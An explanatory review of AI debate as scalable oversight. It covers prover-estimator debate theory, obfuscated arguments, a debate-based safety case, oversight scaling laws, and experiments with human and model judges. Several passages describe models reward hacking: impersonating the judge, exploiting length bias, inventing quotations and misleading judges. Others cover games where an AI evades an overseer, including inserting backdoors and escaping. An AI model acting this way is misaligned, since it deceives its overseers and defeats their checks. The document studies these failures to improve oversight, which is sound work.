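Alice earns points when Bob contradicts himself or the human judge. Suppose Bob gave a claim probability p, and the random draw or the judge then returns z, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice receives (z − p) times a weight if she said "too low", the negative of that amount if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right". She also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The weights grow by a factor ρ at each level, so the human judgment counts most.

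The table shows Alice's average earnings for ρ = 2 and a single split, which gives weights of ¼, ½ and 1. In the first three rows, she defends a true claim with three true sub-claims, any two of which are enough. In the last two rows, her argument needs all eight sub-claims.

| Alice's claim | Bob's estimate for the claim | Bob's estimate for each sub-claim | Opening reward | Random draw | Human judgment | Total |
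|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, two of three needed | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True, two of three needed | 40% | 60% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| True, two of three needed | 40% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| False, one of eight fails | 0% | 87.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True, all eight needed | 0% | 87.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In the second row, Bob wrongly doubts a true claim and keeps his estimates consistent by saying there is a 60% chance that two of the three sub-claims are false. The human judge then exposes him. In the third row, he tells the truth about the sub-claims and is penalized for contradicting his first estimate. In both cases, his penalty is larger than if he had been honest throughout.

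The fourth row is an obfuscated argument. Bob says that exactly one of the eight sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice doesn't know which it is either. If she picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.125 seven times out of eight and loses 0.875 once, so she earns nothing on average and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

In the last row, all eight sub-claims are true, but Bob gives the same estimates. He loses 0.125 by lying, half of what he would lose by being honest. If the argument had a thousand sub-claims, he would lose only 0.001 by lying, and Alice would receive almost as little for telling the truth as for lying.

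### The stability condition

To exclude such cases, the theorem requires stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If the conclusion needs only two of three sub-claims to be true, errors of 40% in each can make it wrong 60% of the time, so ρ must be at least 1.5. If it needs all of eight sub-claims to be true, errors of 12.5% in each can make it wrong every time, so ρ must be at least 8. ρ is the same quantity as the sensitivity in the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues.

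Suppose Alice knows the answer to every sub-claim and splits the question over d levels, with a ρ-stable argument at each. The theorem guarantees that she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. In the example this is 0.25. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some estimator limits her average earnings to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. If she is right on 60% of questions in the example, that limit is 0.15 plus the margin.

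The limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability. An unstable argument can make her lose a debate she deserved to win, but on average it can't earn her more than the limit. Training that lets Bob adapt fully to each version of Alice should therefore push her towards correct answers, as long as stable arguments for them exist.

The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem. The error arose because the first preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one sub-claim given the answers to others). Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error and fixed it by using each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

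### What Bob's estimates cost

To prove that a suitable Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. If Alice can tell his estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to remove that difference, and repeat. This stops after a limited number of adjustments, so the final Bob is a program of limited size that consults Alice many times. But each adjustment requires the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. So the theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one.

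Even this Bob may need far more computing power than Alice. The bound on his size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about 17 million for eight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with an argument that rests on a majority of the medical studies on a drug. If there are 99 studies and Alice lists them all at once, the factor is about 10^89. She therefore has to split her argument into small groups of sub-claims, and the result must still be stable at every level.

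The bound also grows with the square of the precision Bob needs. For ρ = 4, five levels and a guarantee that Alice is right on 95% of questions, this factor is about 1.7 × 10^11. These are upper limits, so a trained estimator might need less.

### What the protocol gives up

Mathematical proofs and contracts usually fail the stability condition because a single error can reverse the conclusion. The standard way of checking a long computation also fails it, because it splits the computation's record into halves that must both be correct. Each split has ρ = 2, and a record of T steps needs log₂ T levels, so ρ^d equals T and debate takes no less work than checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and their protocol for the parts that rest on uncertain evidence.

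In prover-estimator debate, Bob also can't make arguments. He can only lower a probability, whereas in the original debate about Alaska and Bali he could answer the point about the passport with a new fact. He can't cross-examine Alice either, so she may use a word in different senses in different sub-claims. Buhl and colleagues warn that this could make an invalid argument look valid. The guarantee also concerns Alice's average payoff over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict in any single debate.

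Li and colleagues' sampling protocol works for every question, but it needs the same stability condition. Their lower bound implies that for a contract with 1,000 clauses that must all be correct, Bob and the judge together need at least 800 human judgments to reach the right verdict 90% of the time, even if Bob is honest and can read the entire argument. The proof treats human judgment as a black box, and Li and colleagues argue that further progress requires relaxing that assumption. They think it implausible that anyone could do so by reading the "code" behind a person's judgment, and leave open whether another way would work.

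Prover-estimator debate therefore only partly achieves what Barnes and Christiano wanted, which was to tell obfuscated arguments apart from long, honest ones. It rejects both, which prevents false answers from winning, but an honest debater can still know the truth and be unable to defend it.

### The objection from learnability

All this work studies what debaters could do with a given amount of computation. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (November 2026) argued in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that it should instead study what debaters can learn. They doubt that any AI system will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, because no physical computer is likely to be much more powerful than a quantum computer. When a model such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something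 about the cases that occur in nature.

In Lechner and colleagues' model, each round starts with a new question. A Proposer answers it, the Proposer and a Responder exchange arguments, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which of them they face, and nobody shows them the correct answer. The researchers count the Proposer's wrong answers. They define the debate learning dimension of a set of judges through a tree of all possible histories, and prove that it equals the smallest limit on wrong answers that cooperating debaters can guarantee without using randomness.

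One of their results concerns the debaters' goals. Suppose the same question comes up in every round, and the Proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments. The good argument always leads the judge to the truth, while the bad one lets the Responder decide the verdict. If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, a Proposer who starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument never loses, so it never changes either. If the starting answer and argument are random, this happens a quarter of the time, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong.

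A Responder that cares only about its worst-case number of defeats has no reason to avoid agreeing with the Proposer, because a perfect Proposer would beat it in every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only defeats the Responder could have avoided. The Responder then has to contradict the Proposer, who makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

They also give an example in which cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters who follow the improved objective can be wrong half the time. The example shows only that the objective permits this many mistakes, not that it requires them. On some questions in the example, the Proposer can defend the correct answer only by guessing a random bit, so even the best Proposer loses half of those debates in the worst case. A Proposer who gives wrong answers to half of the easy questions gets the same worst-case score,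 and so does one who answers the easy questions correctly after a single mistake.

The result about unreliable judges is more worrying. For some sets of judges with dimension d, k wrong verdicts lead to at least on the order of d × k wrong answers. With d = 10, a judge who errs in 1% of rounds could cause errors in 10% of answers, give or take a constant factor. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, the error rate settles near the share of wrong labels.

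The complexity side's best reply is that its newer theorems don't assume debaters who can solve PSPACE problems. In prover-estimator debate, Alice can be any function, including a trained network, and the guarantee averages over the questions that arise. It therefore covers a model that has learned facts about proteins that nobody else knows, provided it can defend them with a stable argument. Irving separates the question of whether the full computation that debate imitates would be safe even if slightly disturbed from the question of whether training for debate leads to such a computation. Learnability concerns only the second. Lechner and colleagues assume that perfect play before a reliable judge leads to the truth, a claim the debate theorems are meant to establish.

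Still, their criticism exposes a real gap, since nobody can run the procedure that produces the ideal Bob. Their own theory doesn't close it, because it places no limit on the debaters' computing time and they haven't calculated the dimension for a realistic set of human judges.

### Open problems at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda lists several of these gaps as open problems, including whether Bob can manage with less computing power and whether a natural assumption would allow a polynomial-time construction of him. The institute suspects that the exponential-time construction is unavoidable in general. It also wants a protocol that restores counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscation.

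Another problem is how to make fragile arguments stable. Engineers build reliable computers from unreliable parts by adding redundancy, and the institute is looking for similar theorems about arguments in ordinary language. Redundancy works best if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose each of eleven studies has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, but if all eleven rely on the same dataset and are wrong together, the majority is wrong one time in ten. An AI system might present such studies as separate confirmations. The corrected stability condition allows for any dependence between errors, so it guarantees only that the majority is wrong at most 18% of the time.

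Most real arguments also have at least one fragile point, such as the interpretation of the question. The original theorems assume that everyone knows where these points are, which is unrealistic outside mathematics. The institute hopes to weaken the requirements by aiming for honesty instead of correctness, so that a debate returns the model's best guess when no reliable answer is available.

### What the safety case depends on

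The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025 relies on solutions to many of these problems. It compares debate with an imaginary computation that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated person judge every branch. The company would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this computation, and that those answers are mostly true.

| What the company must show | Support in the sketch | What is missing |
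|---|---|---|
| Training can find near-optimal play | fast methods for games small enough to write out as a table | a result for the training of language models |
| Debaters don't withhold strong arguments | several ideas for detecting this | a robust method |
| Debate matches the full computation | hopes for prover-estimator debate | a protocol without its restrictions |
| Small disturbances don't change the answers | none | evidence that real research questions have stable arguments |
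| People judge the final steps without large systematic errors | trial debates on questions with known answers | evidence that the results carry over to other questions |

If a question has no stable argument, the protocol should return no answer, so instability makes the system less useful but not less safe. This could still rule out much of the AI research that the agent in the sketch is meant to do. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that good judgment about research may come from experience with many examples and be hard to defend step by step. Lechner and colleagues expect AI systems to owe their advantage to this kind of learned knowledge.

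The case also requires that sabotage need more bad actions than the agent is likely to take in one run. An agent that takes 2,000 actions per run, one in 1,000 of them bad, takes two bad actions per run on average, so effective sabotage must need considerably more than two. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. The reset after each run is meant to keep errors from building up.

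*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in industries such as aviation, where engineers use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life. It argues that work on AI mostly tries to justify systems after they have been developed. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which sets out how to train the agent and how to keep training it during use. But the sketch names three dangers and develops an argument for only one, false research results. The other two, malicious code hidden in the agent's output and an escape from the data centre, would need separate arguments.

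Buhl and colleagues offer only early ideas for settings where a single error could be disastrous. One is to generate many candidate actions and debate each before the agent carries it out. They say this would lower the risk but not remove it.

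## Whether weak judges do better with these methods in experiments

The theorems about debate assume that the judge does the last check correctly and that the debaters play almost perfectly. In practice, judges skim or trust the wrong speaker, and debaters miss good arguments. Researchers have therefore tested whether weak judges reach the truth more often when they hear both sides. The experiments below use short debates in ordinary language, so they test the basic idea of the 2018 proposal and not later protocols such as prover-estimator debate.

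### Weak judges and baselines

Such a test needs questions that the researchers can answer but the judge can't. Researchers can hide information from the judge, so that the debaters read a text while the judge sees only the passages they quote. Or they can show everything to a less skilled judge, such as a smaller model. The second design is closer to overseeing advanced AI, because people can often see the code or proof a model writes but can't tell whether it is right.

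Researchers compare debate with two baselines. In one, the judge answers alone. In the other, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Many studies assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who believes the adviser 90% of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong, answers correctly in 90% of cases when the adviser is right and 10% when the adviser is wrong, which averages to 50%. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the early studies, one AI judge was about that credulous. Debate can therefore beat consultancy even if judges do no better with debate than they do alone.

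### Hidden texts and visible problems

In 2022, debates of one or two turns failed to help people answer hard questions about texts they couldn't read. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with longer debates in which people were both the debaters and the judges. Most of their 19 participants belonged to a university debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, and lost a few points for every extra round.

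Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The errors suggest that the gap in accuracy would grow if the debaters and advisers were more skilled. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do more often. But when GPT-4 did the arguing, debate was no better than consultancy.

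*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hidden-text test with stronger models. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% when they answered alone to 76% with debate, and human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a model by having it debate itself, and the judge's accuracy rose as the model got better at debating.

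Hiding the story from the judge makes it easier for debate to help, because a debater can win by quoting a decisive sentence that the judge would have found by reading it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested mathematics, coding, logic and image questions that the judge could see in full. Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but by a smaller margin, and it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

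### Larger gaps and chains of overseers

An overseer that can handle a slightly stronger model may fail against a much stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this in four games between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge hears two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

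The study uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A player rated D points below the opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), which is 50% for D = 0 and 9% for D = 400. Each model has a general rating from a public leaderboard and separate ratings for the two roles in each game. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained much more from general ability than overseers did. This was mainly because more capable attackers wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

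Developers might oversee a much more capable model through a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose overseers and targets gain equally from general ability, the game gives an overseer a 200-point advantage over an equally capable target, and the final target is 500 points more capable than the first overseer. The formula used by Engels and colleagues then gives these results.

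| Links in the chain | Overseer's position in each link | Success per link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 100 points ahead | 64% | 11% |

A chain of two links works best here, but it still fails more than 80% of the time. Adding a link makes each step easier but creates another chance to fail.

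For the four actual games and a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues calculate success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates fall for stronger targets. Even Debate, the best of the four, fails almost half the time, which is far from the standards of other dangerous technologies. Debate's success rate also depends on the questions, since more capable judges hardly did better on one of the four question sets. And it assumes that the debaters oppose each other instead of cooperating to deceive the judge.

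### Debate as a source of reward labels

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) tested whether debate gives more accurate labels. A model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect. In their version of consultancy, the model defends its own solution, so it never has to argue for an answer it rejects.

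They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by always answering "correct". They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution itself. Numbers in the model names, other than version numbers, are parameter counts in billions.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
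|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | 7.3–14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. With the critic's help, the judge came within three points of the critic's score. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong solutions. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judges often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

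The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relies on many rounds of reply, but here the critic's first statement produced the whole benefit, and removing the later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second adviser didn't produce the same gain, so the extra computation doesn't explain the critic's benefit.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the successful pairings were also the most capable ones. The result for the largest Qwen model depended on the judge's instructions, so the table gives a range. Suitable tests are also hard to find. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post on the project, reports that the team abandoned several datasets because their correctness labels were often wrong, and others because the models already solved nearly all the problems.

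### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Labels that are accurate at first can become unreliable during training, because the model learns which errors the judge overlooks. This is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested whether debate prevents it. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. The Gemini model writes a solution as "Alice" and criticises it as "Bob". The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes for her, and Bob's is the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, not for training.

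Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising during training while her accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through, she was impersonating the judge or an opponent in almost all her solutions. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Her accuracy with Bob also stayed close to its peak. This matters more than the higher peak because, in tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

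Bob didn't become honest, however. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on Alice losing, and late in training he rarely conceded. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a concurrent experiment with easier problems, in which solutions became more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

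More rounds helped a weaker judge. When the judge had to give its verdict without reasoning first, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. Her reply made no difference with the normal judge.

In another test, they used the known answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth. Bob learned this only slowly, although a version trained just to classify solutions did well. The 2018 theorem assumes the judge accepts correct refutations, and this judge often didn't, perhaps because its verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

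In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a substitute for training that takes less compute. The group generated many solutions and critiques for each question and selected those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the most effective critiques gave no measurable further improvement. A round of rebuttal helped with programming and logic puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs in Lean. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so they could have missed small effects.

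### Human judges in 2026

Most of these experiments use models in place of people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people in October 2026. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposite claims in three short turns each.

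| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved by a statistically significant amount after debate, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The debate group started further from the truth than the consultancy group, and the two groups ended only nine points apart. With about a hundred people per group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Even after a debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

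Combining judges helped more. When small groups of people read a debate and then voted, the share of correct group verdicts rose from 43% to 63%. Discussion after the debate did not help further. Among panels of identical models, discussion could do harm, because models in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. In panels of three, minority models that were right gave up their answer in 26% of cases, while those that were wrong corrected theirs in only 18%. In panels of different models, the minority was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, correct answers should have had the advantage in both kinds of panel.

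For model judges, the effect of debate ranged from a significant gain to a significant loss, so a company that replaces human judges with models can't assume that results from people also apply to models. Human judges have biases too. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyse earlier work in which a simple oversight method seemed to help, and warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

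### How human mistakes limit extra rounds

Each added round of an interactive proof makes a false claim less likely to pass, but only if the verifier carries out every check correctly. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced this assumption with two error rates per round: the chance, q, that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and the chance, e, that the human verifier carries out the check wrongly.

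A round exposes a false claim whenever the person does the check correctly and the check reveals the problem, so a false claim passes one round with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)(1 − q). If the model always supplies what the person asks for, a true claim passes one round with probability at least 1 − e. The person accepts a claim only if it passes every round, so the bounds for n rounds are the nth powers of these.

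Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large matrices, A and B, gives C. A person can test this without repeating the multiplication by choosing a random column x of zeros and ones and checking that A(Bx) equals Cx. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so q is 0.5. If the person makes a mistake in 2% of checks, a false claim passes one round with probability at most 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51.

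| Rounds | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of rejecting a true claim, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 13% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 33% |

If the person wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones, five rounds is the only length that guarantees both. With four rounds, they could accept 6.8% of false claims, and with six, they could reject 11.4% of true ones. If the person makes mistakes in 3% of checks, no length guarantees both. Keeping accepted false claims to 5% still takes five rounds, but they could then reject up to 14% of true claims.

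When time is limited, extra rounds also leave less attention for each check, which makes mistakes more likely. But several small checks can be better than one large one. In an example by Zhang and colleagues with assumed error rates, a person may accept a false claim 6.2% of the time when multiplying the matrices in full, compared with 3.3% when doing five random checks that take the same total effort.

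Weak checks are much less useful. If the conference schedule from the earlier example breaks only one of 100 requirements, a random check misses the problem 99% of the time. If 10% of checks also give the wrong answer, the organiser needs more than 300 checks to reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to 5%.

Nobody has measured these two rates for people who check AI systems' answers. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of the wrong ones. When Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers to these questions, Haiku accepted 6–9% of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer evidence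 that an answer was right. A more capable pair did better on the same test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioning GPT-5.5, accepted 73% of the correct first answers and 37% of the wrong ones.
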